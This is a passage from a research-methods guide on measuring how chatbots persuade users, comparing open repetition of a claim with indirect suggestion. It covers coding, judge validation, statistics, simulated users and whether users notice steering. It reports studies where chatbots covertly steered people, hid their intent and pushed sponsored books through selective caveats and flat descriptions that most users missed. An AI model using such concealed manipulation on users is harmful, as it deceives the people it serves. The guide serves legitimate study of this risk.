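Random assignment decides which prompt a participant's chatbot receives, but the chatbot may not follow it. With GPT-6.1-sol, the affirmation condition might have turned out to be a second neutral condition. Shen and colleagues had people read a sample of conversations to check that the model had pursued its assigned incentive.

For repeated affirmation, coders count restatements of the target claim in each conversation. A sentence counts if it asserts, in any wording, that the city should introduce the charge. Reasons for the charge, questions, and summaries of the participant's own view don't count. In the invented experiment, the target is six restatements under affirmation and none in the other two conditions. A suggestion conversation with even one restatement is impure. Coders should also note any fact that isn't on the sheet.

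Indirect suggestion has no sentence stating the conclusion for the tester to count. Instead, the tester gives a mixed set of transcripts to readers who know neither the conditions nor the chatbot's instructions. For each transcript, the readers say whether the chatbot's replies favor the charge, oppose it or favor neither side, and copy out any sentence that states the conclusion. If the suggestion condition worked, readers will choose "favor" much more often for suggestion transcripts than for neutral ones, but will find no sentence to copy from the suggestion transcripts.

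Readers should judge which conclusion the replies favor rather than whether the chatbot had a hidden goal, which is much harder to tell. Jiang and colleagues asked two annotators whether each of 50 pushes came from an assistant with a concealed goal or one with no goal. One annotator was right 56% of the time and the other 66%, compared with about half for guessing.

The readers also need to see the participant's messages, because the same reply can pressure the participant in one context and not in another. Jiang and colleagues took replies that exploited a customer's situation when paired with one version of the customer's message but not when paired with its opposite. A trained classifier given only the reply did no better than chance on these, while one given both the message and the reply was right 96.1% of the time.

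A further check compares how the model describes the favored and unfavored options. Salvi and colleagues coded each book description separately, using the same list of strategies for sponsored and unsponsored books, and subtracted one group's rate from the other's. Chatbots told to persuade attached caveats or dampening language to unsponsored books 55 percentage points more often than to sponsored ones. This difference distinguishes a model that hedges selectively from one that hedges about everything. In the invented experiment, coders would compare the caveats, word counts and positions given to the benefits and costs of the charge.

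Coders who look for omissions need the fact sheet as well as the transcript, because the transcript alone doesn't show what was left out. *What People Choose Not to Say* (2026), a benchmark for information manipulation in conversation, likewise gave its human checkers the full evidence, not just the clip in question.

The tester should fix a failing prompt during a pilot, where simulated users are good enough. In the real experiment, the tester should keep every participant in the main analysis, including those whose chatbot strayed from its instructions. A chatbot may stop repeating its claim mainly when people object. Dropping those conversations would then remove the most resistant people from only the affirmation group and make repeated affirmation look more persuasive than it is.

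### Coders and model judges

Two coders can agree often without the label meaning much. Suppose they each read 100 transcripts, each finds suggestion in 10, and they agree on 90 transcripts overall. Because both say "no" so often, they would agree on about 82 by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

**κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).**

Kappa here is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. Under a common rule of thumb, values above 0.60 indicate substantial agreement and values above 0.80 indicate almost perfect agreement.

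A large test produces too many transcripts for people to read, so testers usually have a language model label them. They have to check the model's labels against human labels, and they should also measure how well people agree with each other. In *What People Choose Not to Say*, two people agreed with a kappa of 0.782, and the labels from a system of language-model agents agreed with human labels at 0.819. The system thus did about as well as another person would have, but with only 100 samples, the small gap in its favor is little evidence that it did better.

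The validation transcripts must be new, because coders normally revise their definitions after discussing disagreements, and scoring the judge on the same transcripts will overstate its accuracy. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026), an analysis of comments by covert language-model agents, reports kappas of 0.895 and 0.920 between its model and two human raters. It describes the accuracy figures from this check as an upper bound because the evaluation set had helped shape the coding scheme. Salvi and colleagues instead settled their definitions over several rounds and then tested them on 75 descriptions they had held back.

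Leaving out disputed cases also makes a judge look more accurate than it is. Jiang and colleagues report kappas of 0.88 and 0.89 between their model judges and people, but only for the 252 of 300 replies on which two annotators already agreed. Akbulut and colleagues instead had experts label a few deliberately difficult replies. On Krippendorff's alpha, a similar measure where 0 is again chance, the experts' agreement was 0.15 with the model judge and −0.046 with laypeople. When people agree this little, the tester has no reliable answers to grade the judge against and should sharpen the definition first.

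Model judges also detect implied persuasion less reliably than open persuasion. Modzelewski and colleagues asked four models whether passages were persuasive and scored them with F1, which combines the share of persuasive passages a judge finds with how often its "persuasive" labels are right. F1 was about 20% lower for subtle rewrites than for the human-written originals, and about 5% higher for intensified rewrites. The subtle passages may still have contained stated claims, so this is indirect evidence about suggestion as defined here. The four judges, which included GPT-4.1 Mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, are much less capable than today's best models.

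Coding of the shopping conversations supports the same conclusion. Human coders averaged a kappa of 0.87 across all strategies but only 0.67 on "understated description", where the chatbot mentions a book briefly and flatly. That label was also one of the model judges' weakest.

A judge that detects one technique more reliably than the other can bias a propensity score. Suppose a model uses affirmation in 40 of 100 conversations and suggestion in another 40. A judge that catches 95% of the affirmation and 75% of the suggestion will report 38 conversations with affirmation and 30 with suggestion, and the model will seem to prefer affirmation. Testers should validate the judge separately for each technique and publish both detection rates.

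A model judge shouldn't decide which conversations were persuasive. In *A Hybrid Theory and Data-driven Approach to Persuasion Detection*, Hoang, Ransom and colleagues (2025) asked three models which of two Reddit comments had changed the original poster's mind. The models were right 57% to 65% of the time. Accuracy rose to between 73% and 83% when the models rated separate features, such as how interesting or truthful a comment seemed, and a trained classifier combined the ratings. Some of that gain probably came from the training, but asking a judge narrow questions still seems better than asking for a single overall verdict.

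### Choosing the dose

For repeated affirmation, the dose is the number of times the model states the claim. One group might hear it once, another three times and another six, in conversations of equal length. This would show whether each repetition adds to the effect or the effect levels off or reverses.

Six statements in ten minutes may work differently from one a day for six days. To separate the effect of spacing from the effect of number, a tester can give one group all six statements in a single conversation and another group one a day. The daily group will also have more conversations, so it needs its own neutral group that returns just as often. Some people will stop coming back, and if more of them leave the affirmation group than the neutral group, those who remain may be the ones who minded the repetition least.

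The dose of suggestion is harder to set. The tester can vary how many replies contain a slanted description or a leading question, then check that readers see a stronger lean in the transcripts with more of them. Six slanted replies and six open statements aren't equal doses just because the counts match, so a test at one dose can show only which technique, as used in that test, moved people further, not which is stronger in general.

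Most of the experiments described so far, including the shopping study, lasted a single session, so they can't show the effect of a chatbot repeating the same point every evening.

### Consent and debriefing

Telling participants in the undisclosed conditions about the chatbot's aim beforehand would spoil the test. Salvi and colleagues recruited only people who had agreed to take part in studies involving deception, and a university ethics board approved the experiment. This protects participants, but people who expect deception may be more suspicious than ordinary users, so the test could overstate how often users notice steering. Independent reviewers should also confirm that the claim is harmless enough for participants to leave believing it.

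The debriefing comes after the last rating and the last question about whether participants noticed anything. Akbulut and colleagues used a video, a written explanation and a compulsory quiz, which is safer than a page people can click past. People in the suggestion group may never have realized which claim the chatbot was steering them toward, so their debriefing has to name it, point out the slanted passages and supply anything the chatbot left out. The affirmation group's debriefing should repeat the claim no more than necessary, since familiarity may make a claim seem truer.

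If the tester wants to know whether the effect lasts a week, debriefing people immediately will spoil the second measurement, but waiting leaves them misled for that week. A delay is easier to defend for an invented city's traffic charge than for a supplement someone might buy in the meantime. The tester can also ask for one more rating after the debriefing, which may not fully undo the change. When Salvi and colleagues revealed which books they had promoted and let people choose again between their book and a dollar, most of those who had kept their book the first time kept it again.

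## Scoring belief change

After the conversations in the invented traffic experiment, the tester has a starting and a final rating from each of the 1,200 participants. Suppose support for the charge rose by an average of 1.0 point in the neutral group, 5.0 points under repeated affirmation and 4.0 points under indirect suggestion. Individual changes had a standard deviation of 20 points in every group.

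### The persuasive effect and its margin of error

Subtracting the neutral group's change gives a persuasive effect of 5.0 − 1.0 = 4.0 points for affirmation and 4.0 − 1.0 = 3.0 points for suggestion. To compare results from different rating scales, researchers often convert the effect into standard deviations:

**standardized effect = persuasive effect / standard deviation.**

Dividing by 20 gives 0.20 and 0.15. Some researchers divide by the standard deviation of the starting ratings instead of the changes, as Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) do in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*. If the starting ratings in the traffic experiment had a standard deviation of 30, affirmation would score 0.13 instead of 0.20. Testers should therefore publish the effect in points and say which standard deviation they used.

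Standardizing effects doesn't make different questions equivalent. *A reproducible systematic map of research on the illusory truth effect*, a survey of studies on repetition and belief, counted 19 ways of asking people how true a statement is, from yes-or-no answers to 100-point scales, and found that nobody had validated them. A standardized effect on answers to "How true is this?" may not predict the effect on answers to "How far do you support this?"

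Each effect in the traffic experiment compares two groups of 400 people, so its standard error is

**√(20²/400 + 20²/400) ≈ 1.4 points.**

A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors, or 2.8 points, on either side of the estimate.

| Comparison | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmation and neutral | 4.0 | 1.2 to 6.8 |
| Suggestion and neutral | 3.0 | 0.2 to 5.8 |
| Affirmation and suggestion | 1.0 | −1.8 to 3.8 |

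Both techniques probably raised support, but the tester can't rank them or conclude that they are equally strong. The data are compatible with affirmation being almost four points stronger and with suggestion being almost two points stronger.

Comparing each technique only with the neutral group can easily mislead. If the effect of suggestion had been 2.5 points, with an interval from −0.3 to 5.3, a careless report might have concluded that affirmation works and suggestion doesn't. But the difference between the two techniques would have been only 1.5 points, with an interval from −1.3 to 4.3, which includes zero.

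To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap between two techniques, a test needs roughly

**people per condition = 15.7 × (standard deviation / gap)².**

This comes to about 6,300 people per condition for a gap of one point, 1,600 for two points and 700 for three. Before recruiting anyone, the tester should decide how large a gap would change the decision that the test is meant to inform. Averaging each person's answers about several related statements makes the scores less noisy, and so does using a statistical model that accounts for starting ratings. Either can reduce the number of people needed, though probably not enough to detect a one-point gap with a small sample.

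The choice of control group changes the size of both effects but not the gap between them. If the tester had used a chat about an unrelated topic as the control, and support in that group had risen by 0.2 points, the effects would have been 4.8 and 3.8 points, still 1 point apart.

The direction of each change also matters. In the experiment by Shen and colleagues, ratings moved by about 16 points on average, counting movement in either direction. The persuasive effect was 4.39 points, because much of the movement was away from the intended position or would have happened anyway. Reporting average movement without its direction will usually make a chatbot seem much more persuasive than it is.

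### Flips and strengthening

An average rise of four points could mean that everyone moved four points, or that one person in ten moved 40. The two counts that Akbulut and colleagues use can tell these apart. A **belief flip** is a crossing to the model's side of the midpoint. **Belief strengthening** is a move of at least half the remaining distance to the end of the scale by someone who was already on the model's side or exactly at 50. If the chatbot favors the charge, the rules work like this:

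| Start | End | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49 | 51 | +2 | Flip |
| 5 | 45 | +40 | No flip |
| 60 | 78 | +18 | No strengthening (80 needed) |
| 90 | 95 | +5 | Strengthening |

A count of flips includes a two-point change that crosses the midpoint but misses a 40-point change that doesn't, so it can't replace the average. The exact threshold for a flip can matter too. In the health experiments, a person who ended at exactly 50 had flipped, while in the policy experiments they had to pass 50. Someone who starts at 100 can't go any higher, so the tester should decide beforehand to leave such people out of the strengthening count.

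Akbulut and colleagues score both measures as **odds ratios**. The odds of an outcome are the number of people who had it divided by the number who didn't. In the finance experiments, 316 people strengthened their belief under explicit steering and 328 didn't, so the odds were 0.96. Among those who read the cards, 99 did and 489 didn't, for odds of 0.20. The odds ratio is

**(316/328) / (99/489) ≈ 4.8,**

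with a 95% interval from 3.7 to 6.2. This doesn't mean that strengthening was 4.8 times as common. The shares were 49% and 17%, so it was about 2.9 times as common. Since readers often confuse the two, testers should print the percentages beside the odds ratio.

An odds ratio also depends heavily on the control group. Suppose half of the people who chat with a model strengthen their belief. The model's odds ratio would be 4.9 compared with the finance cards, but 0.73 compared with the health cards, which strengthened the belief of 58% of their readers. In the second comparison, the model would appear to weaken belief.

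### When the user already agrees

An average can hide validation. Suppose 80 of the 400 people in each group start at 90 and the other 320 oppose the charge. Under repeated affirmation, 60 of the 80 supporters rise to 98 and the opponents show no average change. In the neutral group, only 20 supporters rise to 98. The average change is 1.2 points under affirmation and 0.4 in the neutral group, so the persuasive effect is 0.8 points. With the same standard error as before, the interval runs from −2.0 to 3.6, and the tester would report no clear effect.

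Among the supporters, however, 75% became more convinced under affirmation, compared with 25% in the neutral group. The odds ratio is (60/20) / (20/60) = 9. The average did not reflect this because supporters were a fifth of the group and none of them could rise by more than ten points.

This ceiling also complicates comparisons between persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems and people arguing for the same policies. The AI's advantage was 8.7 points among people with fairly low starting agreement (the 25th percentile) and 3.7 points among those with fairly high agreement (the 75th). The researchers think the advantage may have shrunk partly because supporters had less room to move. A tester who compares affirmation with suggestion should check that the groups had similar starting ratings and report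 supporters and opponents separately.

The strengthening measure has its own weakness near the top of the scale. A person at 90 needs to move only five points to count as strengthened, and ratings can easily drift that much on their own. The neutral group's strengthening rate shows how often this happens.

A separate confidence rating can detect some changes that the belief rating misses because of its ceiling. After each belief rating, the tester asks "How sure are you of that answer?" on another 0–100 scale, and calculates the effect in the same way. For example, someone might rate their support for the charge at 100 both before and after the conversation, while their confidence rises from 60 to 90. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) reports this kind of rise in confidence when an AI system chose its information to fit what users already suspected.

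The tester should score belief and confidence separately. A pushy chatbot may make some participants surer of their opposition while their support stays at 20, and in a combined score they could cancel out the people the chatbot persuaded. If the target claim has a correct answer, the tester should also score accuracy.

### Ratings during the conversation

Two ratings, one before the replies and one after, can't show when a belief changed. If support rises from 40 to 45 over six replies, the first statement of the claim may have caused the whole increase, or it may have raised support to 55 before later statements lowered it to 45.

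Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, introduce PersuasionTrace, a platform that asks for the same 0–100 rating after every message from the persuader. The model, OpenAI's GPT-5, argued for a statement if the participant started at 50 or below and against it otherwise. The score is

**(final rating − starting rating) × s,**

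where s is 1 if the model argues for the statement and −1 if it argues against it. A participant who starts at 70 and ends at 55 after hearing arguments against it scores +15.

The researchers used a clustering algorithm to sort the ratings from 84 conversations about whether social media is making people stupid. In one group of 44 people, beliefs ended about 4 points closer to the model's side. In the other group of 40, they ended about 44 points closer, after a large early shift and a partial drift back. An average across the whole sample would describe almost nobody in it. The split is limited as a finding because the researchers told the algorithm to find two groups, and they say it mostly separated people by how far they moved. The model was free to argue as it liked, so the early shift is evidence about ordinary persuasion, not about repetition, explicitness or concealment in particular.

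The method could show what each restatement adds in a test of repeated affirmation, but it has the serious drawback that the question itself can expose participants to the claim. If the question reads "The city should introduce the charge", participants in the neutral group see the claim after every reply, and the truth effect may raise their ratings too. In the suggestion group, the question states the conclusion that the chatbot is supposed to leave unstated. Moore, Goodman and colleagues also warn that repeated questions may encourage people to keep their answers stable.

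Questions asked during a conversation can affect the model's final rating. A tester can limit this effect by using open wording, such as "How do you feel about the proposed charge?", and by asking questions in only a randomly chosen half of the conversations. If final ratings differ between the halves, the questions affected the result. The main comparison should use the conversations without these questions.

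Moore, Goodman and colleagues cite survey research showing that people give biased answers when asked afterward how much a conversation changed their mind, because they tend to answer a different question, such as how they feel about the topic now.

### Simulated users

Most testers can't recruit 6,300 people per condition, so a model that plays the user is an attractive alternative. PersuasionTrace includes an unusually careful one. Most simulated users are language models told to act like a person, but this one keeps a **Bayesian network**, a set of linked beliefs, each with a probability. For example, the belief that social media are making people stupid might depend on the belief that short videos reduce attention spans.

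A language model breaks each message into separate points and estimates which beliefs each point concerns, whether it supports or opposes them, and how strongly. The simulator then adjusts the odds of those beliefs. Suppose a point about short videos has a strength of 0.5, after weighting for relevance and rhetoric, and a direction of 0.8, where 1 is full support. The simulator multiplies the odds by 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 1.4, which raises a belief from 50% to about 58%. Linked beliefs then change too, and the language model writes a reply that fits the updated beliefs.

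A model judge rated how human the conversations and ratings looked, giving the network 81 out of 100, real participants 80 and a user simulated by an ordinary language model 65. The researchers also compared the simulators' final beliefs with those of matched participants, and found an average error of 0.143 for the network and 0.145 for the ordinary model. So the network looked much more human than the ordinary model but was hardly better at matching what people ended up believing.

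In a check that bears directly on repeated affirmation, the researchers built a "naive" persuader that only declared the statement true or false in each turn. Ordinary language-model users moved about 8 points more on a 100-point scale in response to this than to GPT-5's arguments. One of them went from 3 to 92 under bare repetition after GPT-5 had barely moved it. The naive persuader ranked second of six by its effect on these users, ahead of four frontier models, but it ranked last with the Bayesian network.

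Repeated affirmation would therefore score as very powerful in a test that used one simulator and weak in a test that used the other. The researchers consider the second result the sensible one because they hold that restating a claim isn't persuasion. But they didn't try the naive persuader on people, and the truth effect suggests that people respond somewhat to bare repetition, so the network might underestimate its effect. Until someone compares the simulators with people, we can't tell from either one how strong repeated affirmation is.

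*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) gives more general grounds for caution. The study showed eight models pairs of Reddit replies, one of which had changed the original poster's mind, and asked about each reply separately. The models' answers agreed only slightly with the real outcomes, with kappas from 0.08 to 0.18. Some models mostly rejected arguments that had worked, and others accepted arguments that hadn't. The models agreed with each other considerably more than with people, so averaging several models' answers wouldn't solve the problem. Assertive wording, which is one difference between open affirmation and a hint, made a reply slightly more likely to persuade a person but had no detectable effect on the models.

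Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, had six models each imitate 391 British participants individually. When the models knew a person's real starting opinion, five of the six showed no significant bias in their average predictions. GPT-5-Mini had the smallest average bias, about 0.01 points on a five-point scale, because its overestimates and underestimates canceled out. Its typical error for an individual was 0.82 points. All six models changed their opinions more often than people did but by smaller amounts, and most gave too many neutral answers, which would distort any count of flips and strengthening. The predictions failed altogether without the real starting opinions, which simulated users normally lack because they aren't based on real people.

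Before using simulated users to rank the two techniques, the tester should also try both on people and check that the simulator reproduces the difference between the techniques. This check requires the large human experiment that the simulator was supposed to replace.

### Measuring again later

A rating taken straight after a conversation may reflect a lasting change of opinion or a passing wish to go along with the chatbot. Shen and colleagues note that they can't tell which from their experiment. To distinguish the two, researchers can ask every group again a week or a month later and recalculate the persuasive effect. The **retention ratio** is the later effect divided by the immediate one.

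Suppose that after a month the effects in the traffic experiment fall from 4.0 to 1.0 for affirmation and from 3.0 to 1.5 for suggestion. The retention ratios are 25% and 50%, and suggestion now has the larger effect. *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths* (2025) compared conversations with an AI tutor and textbook reading as ways of correcting false beliefs. There, too, the early advantage faded. The tutor had the larger effect at first, but much of the difference was gone two months later.

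Retention ratios need careful interpretation because they divide one uncertain estimate by another. If the immediate effect could be anywhere between 0.2 and 5.8 points, a tester can learn very little from a ratio of 50%. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) reports a retention ratio of 1.02 after 14 days, but it also tests the difference between the immediate and later effects directly and gives an interval for that difference, which is a better basis for a conclusion. The ratio is more informative when the persuasive effect is large, as in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025), where 36% to 42% of the effect remained after a month.

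The effects of affirmation and suggestion may fade at different rates, though the reasons to expect this don't all point the same way. If repetition works by making a claim familiar, its effect should shrink as familiarity fades. In *The Trajectory of Truth* (Henderson, Simons and Barr, 2021), people read trivia statements and later rated the truth of those statements and new ones. Repeated statements seemed truer immediately, after a day, after a week and after a month, but the advantage shrank with time. An earlier meta-analysis had found no such decline. The experiment isolates repetition, but its statements came from a survey rather than a chatbot trying to persuade people.

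Forgetting could also strengthen belief in a repeated claim. A user who discounts the claim because a pushy chatbot made it may later remember the claim and forget the chatbot, which psychologists call the sleeper effect. People may also hold on to indirectly suggested conclusions longer, if Reboul is right that they take them for their own ideas. Or the leading questions may only have kept their attention on the benefits for ten minutes, and the effect could vanish the next time they think about paying $6 a day.

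As with repeated conversations, dropout can bias the result, so the tester should compare return rates between groups. Of the 608 people in Henderson and colleagues' sample, 507 completed every phase and met the inclusion criteria.

*Talk2AI* (2026) criticizes treating attitude change as a single end point. In its study, each participant discussed one topic with the same model over four weeks. A similar design would suit a test of the sleep coach that steers every evening's chat toward supplement A.

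### Attitudes and actions

Many designers of persuasion tests care about belief because they expect it to affect what people do. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues tested that expectation in two experiments with 17,950 responses from British adults. Models tried to get participants to sign a real petition on a subject such as nuclear disarmament or the treatment of pigs. A signature counted only if the person entered their name and email address on a separate website. Participants also rated their support for the petition on a seven-point scale before and after the conversation. The control group discussed an unrelated topic.

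The conversations raised support, and they raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. But the versions that raised support most weren't the ones that raised signing most. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across the 15 combinations of model and prompt in the first experiment, and 0.18 across the eight persuasion strategies in the second. Giving people facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing attitudes and the worst for getting signatures, at 16.2 points. A prompt that let the model choose among all the strategies raised signing by 23.7 points.

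These correlations rest on only 15 and eight data points, with 95% intervals from about −0.5 to 0.5 and from −0.6 to 0.8, so a fairly strong relationship is still possible. The strategies also differed little in their effect on signing, which makes any correlation harder to find. And since the comparison is between versions of the chatbot, the individuals who changed their minds may still have been likelier to sign. The comparison does undermine the assumption that a technique will rank the same on behavior as on a belief scale. All the persuading models had instructions to hide their aim, and none of the comparisons isolated repetition or explicitness, so either affirmation or suggestion could rank higher.

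Attitudes changed mostly among participants who hadn't supported the petition beforehand, while the increase in signing came mostly from those who had. A check by the researchers indicated that the ceiling on the rating scale didn't explain this difference. The difference matters for validation because a chatbot that keeps agreeing with a supporter might leave their rating at 90 and still get them to act. In the traffic experiment, the tester could end by inviting every participant to write a short comment to the city council, then compare how many in each group write one in favor of the charge.

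## Scoring whether users notice

Two people may both move five points toward supporting the traffic charge, one knowing that the chatbot was pushing it and the other believing they had worked it out alone. Only the person who knows can discount the chatbot's advice, ask for the other side or leave. Their belief ratings change by the same amount, so the tester has to ask them whether they noticed the chatbot pushing.

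### Four things to notice

A participant in the traffic experiment might notice that their conversation partner is an AI, that it is trying to change their view, that it favors the charge, or that it is using leading questions to persuade them. People can notice one of these and miss the others. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 98% of participants knew they had talked to an AI even without a label. A user quoted in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) noticed the chatbot's intent but not its technique: "it was trying to push me, but I didn't know how".

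Each of the four needs its own question.

| What a participant may notice | Possible question | Correct answer in the suggestion group |
|---|---|---|
| The partner is an AI | "Who or what were you talking to?" | An AI |
| It wants to persuade | "Was it trying to change your view?" | Yes |
| The direction | "Which view was it steering you toward?" | Support for the charge |
| The technique | "Which part of the conversation gave you that impression?" | A slanted description, a one-sided caveat or a leading question |

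A combined score can hide what people missed. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr averaged agreement with three statements: that the partner was trying to influence the participant's opinion, that the participant was aware of this while chatting, and that the participant could tell which strategies the partner was using. The first two are about intent and the third is about technique. None is about which side the partner favored, so a participant who got the side wrong could still score high.

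The noticing rate is the share of people who report being steered and name the right direction. Identifying the technique belongs in a separate score, because a user can resist a sales pitch without being able to say how it works.

### How to ask

An open question gives participants the fewest hints about the chatbot's aim. Before revealing that aim, Smith and colleagues asked participants what they thought the AI assistant had been trying to achieve. Anyone who answers "to get me to back the charge" has noticed both that the chatbot was trying to persuade them and in which direction. But open questions tend to undercount the people who noticed, because some of them will write only that the chatbot was trying to help. Two coders who don't know which condition each participant was in also have to read all the answers.

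A yes/no question is easier to score, but it suggests the possibility of steering to people who hadn't thought of it. Some will look back on an ordinary conversation and decide it was suspicious. Others will say yes because they assume the researcher had a reason to ask.

People can also report things that never happened. In the experiment by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 29.5% of those who saw no AI label later said they had seen one. But among those who saw only the AI label, 1.4% wrongly said they had also seen a notice about the chatbot's persuasive intent. False reports can be rare for one question and common for another in the same survey, so testers can't rely on a false alarm rate measured elsewhere.

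Studies differ widely in how many users notice persuasion, probably in part because they ask about it under different conditions. In *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection*, Werner, Soraperra and colleagues (2024) had 528 people discuss two Haruki Murakami novels with a GPT-4 shopping assistant that favored one of them. Afterward, about 61% said the assistant had tried to influence their choice, and 96.3% of these people correctly named the book it favored. In the larger shopping experiment by Salvi and colleagues, only 22.3% reported bias from a chatbot instructed to persuade. But Werner and colleagues had told participants in advance that the assistant served a seller who preferred to sell some books, and had offered a £2 bonus for correct answers about steering, so the lower figure doesn't show that chatbots had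 become harder to detect by 2026.

Asking people to point to the passage is the most demanding method. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026) put a flag icon beside each chatbot message so that participants could mark any they thought manipulative. Each of the 150 participants received 28 messages, 10 of them scripted to contain a manipulative pattern. Eighty percent of participants flagged none of the 10. Some may have noticed a pattern but not flagged it because they were busy planning a trip. The icon could also make people notice more than they otherwise would, since it reminds them that messages may be manipulative.

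Asking participants to mark where they noticed persuasion works better for repeated affirmation, which appears in specific sentences. In indirect suggestion, the slant may lie in the order of the facts or in something the chatbot left out. Testers should let participants mark several passages or write "something was missing", and should check how often people in the neutral group mark passages.

A sensible order is to take the final belief rating, then ask the open question, the yes/no question and the question about direction, and finally show the transcript and ask for the passage. Participants shouldn't be able to go back and change earlier answers. If the tester plans to measure beliefs again a month later, only a random half of each group should get the noticing questions on the first day, because the questions might make people reconsider the conversation and weaken the effect the tester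 wants to follow.

### Correcting for false alarms

Suppose 10% of the neutral group in the traffic experiment report steering, compared with 60% under repeated affirmation and 20% under indirect suggestion. Suppose also, for simplicity, that everyone who reports steering says it favored the charge. The 10% is the false alarm rate, so some of the reports in the other groups would have occurred without any steering.

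A common correction assumes that people either notice or don't, and that those who don't notice report steering as often as the neutral group does:

**guess-corrected share = (hit rate − false alarm rate) / (1 − false alarm rate).**

The estimated share of people who noticed the steering is (0.60 − 0.10) / 0.90 ≈ 0.56 for affirmation and (0.20 − 0.10) / 0.90 ≈ 0.11 for suggestion. The 95% intervals are about 0.50 to 0.61 and 0.06 to 0.16, respectively. In the suggestion group of 400, 80 people report steering, but by this estimate only about 44 noticed it and the other 36 guessed.

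Noticing may also be a matter of degree. **Sensitivity**, or d′ ("d prime"), assumes that everyone finishes the conversation with some amount of suspicion and reports steering if it passes a threshold. It measures how far steering raises the average suspicion, in standard deviations:

**d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate),**

where z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. A proportion of 0.60 corresponds to 0.25, 0.20 to −0.84, and 0.10 to −1.28. So d′ is 0.25 + 1.28 = 1.53 for affirmation and −0.84 + 1.28 = 0.44 for suggestion. A d′ of zero would mean that people couldn't tell steering from a neutral conversation at all.

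| | Neutral | Affirmation | Suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported steering | 10% | 60% | 20% |
| Guess-corrected share | – | 0.56 | 0.11 |
| d′ | – | 1.53 | 0.44 |

The two scores can disagree when the wording of a question changes. Suppose a more leading question raises the false alarm rate to 30% without making people any better at telling steering from neutral advice. If d′ stays the same, 84% of the affirmation group and 47% of the suggestion group will report steering. The guess-corrected shares will rise to 0.78 and 0.24, so the share who noticed suggestion will seem to have doubled. d′ is therefore safer for comparing tests that used different questions, provided its assumptions roughly hold. The guess-corrected share is easier to explain because it estimates how many people noticed. Since nobody can be sure which assumptions are right, the tester should publish the raw percentages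 as well.

If nobody in a small neutral group reports steering, d′ becomes infinite. A usual remedy is to add 0.5 to both the number of people who reported steering and the number who didn't, in every group.

Neither score can be calculated without a group that got no steering. Werner and colleagues left this group out, arguing that its choices would fall between those of people steered toward one book and people steered toward the other. That may be true, but it doesn't tell us how many people would accuse an even-handed assistant of bias. The researchers did allow for guessing about the direction of steering. To the people who got both the yes/no question and the direction right, they added half of those who had reported no steering, since half of these would have picked the right book by chance. The result was 78.4%, compared with 50% for pure guessing. This shows that people often know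 the direction, but the false alarm rate remains unknown.

### The shopping experiment

Salvi and colleagues measured both what participants chose and what they noticed in a study of 2,012 regular e-book readers. Participants searched a catalog of 5,495 Kindle books and picked one, expecting to receive it. The system randomly designated a fifth of the books each person saw as sponsored, so someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

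| Condition | How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search with placement | Put them at the top of each results page | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat with placement | Showed them first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat with persuasion | Argued for them, on instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chat with persuasion, disclosed | Did the same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
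| Chat with persuasion, concealed | Argued for them, on instructions to hide its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Moving from search to chat made little difference by itself. Instructing the models to persuade raised sponsored choices by 34.4 percentage points over chat with placement, and the result didn't differ significantly across the five models.

The detection score is an average in which people who reported no bias got zero, and everyone else got the percentage of the books they named that were sponsored. A score of 17.9% could therefore mean that few people noticed bias, or that many did but named the wrong books. The separate figures suggest that few people noticed. In the undisclosed persuasion chat, 22.3% reported bias, and on average 80.1% of the books they named were sponsored. With concealed persuasion, the figures were 14.6% and 68.0%.

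Every condition contained some promotion, so the experiment did not measure a false alarm rate. The search condition gives a rough idea of how much this matters. Search users who reported bias were correct for 24.4% of the books they named, hardly better than guessing. Dividing the group's detection score of 2.9% by 24.4% suggests that about 12% of the group reported bias. If 12% would also report bias after a neutral conversation, the share corrected for guessing would be about 12% for undisclosed persuasion and 3% for concealed persuasion. The true false alarm rate may be lower, since some search users may have noticed real promotion.

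Fewer people noticed the promotion in the concealed chat, but that chat also promoted the books less and raised sponsored choices by only about 14 points over chat with placement. So we can't tell from this test of an instruction to conceal intent whether people notice suggestion less than affirmation when the two are equally strong.

How the models described the unsponsored books was the best predictor of users' choices. If a chatbot attached caveats to every unsponsored book and to no sponsored one, the user was 20.9 percentage points more likely to choose a sponsored book than if it hedged equally about both. The corresponding figure was 18.9 points for perfunctory descriptions of the unsponsored books, and 11.8 points for telling users that a sponsored book suited their tastes. Superlatives did not predict choice, probably because the models used them for sponsored books in nearly every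 conversation.

Selective hedging and flat descriptions are forms of indirect suggestion, and a user watching for sales talk could easily miss them. But the researchers didn't assign these tactics to the models, so the figures show only correlations. They also didn't code how often a chatbot repeated its recommendation, so the analysis can't compare suggestion with affirmation.

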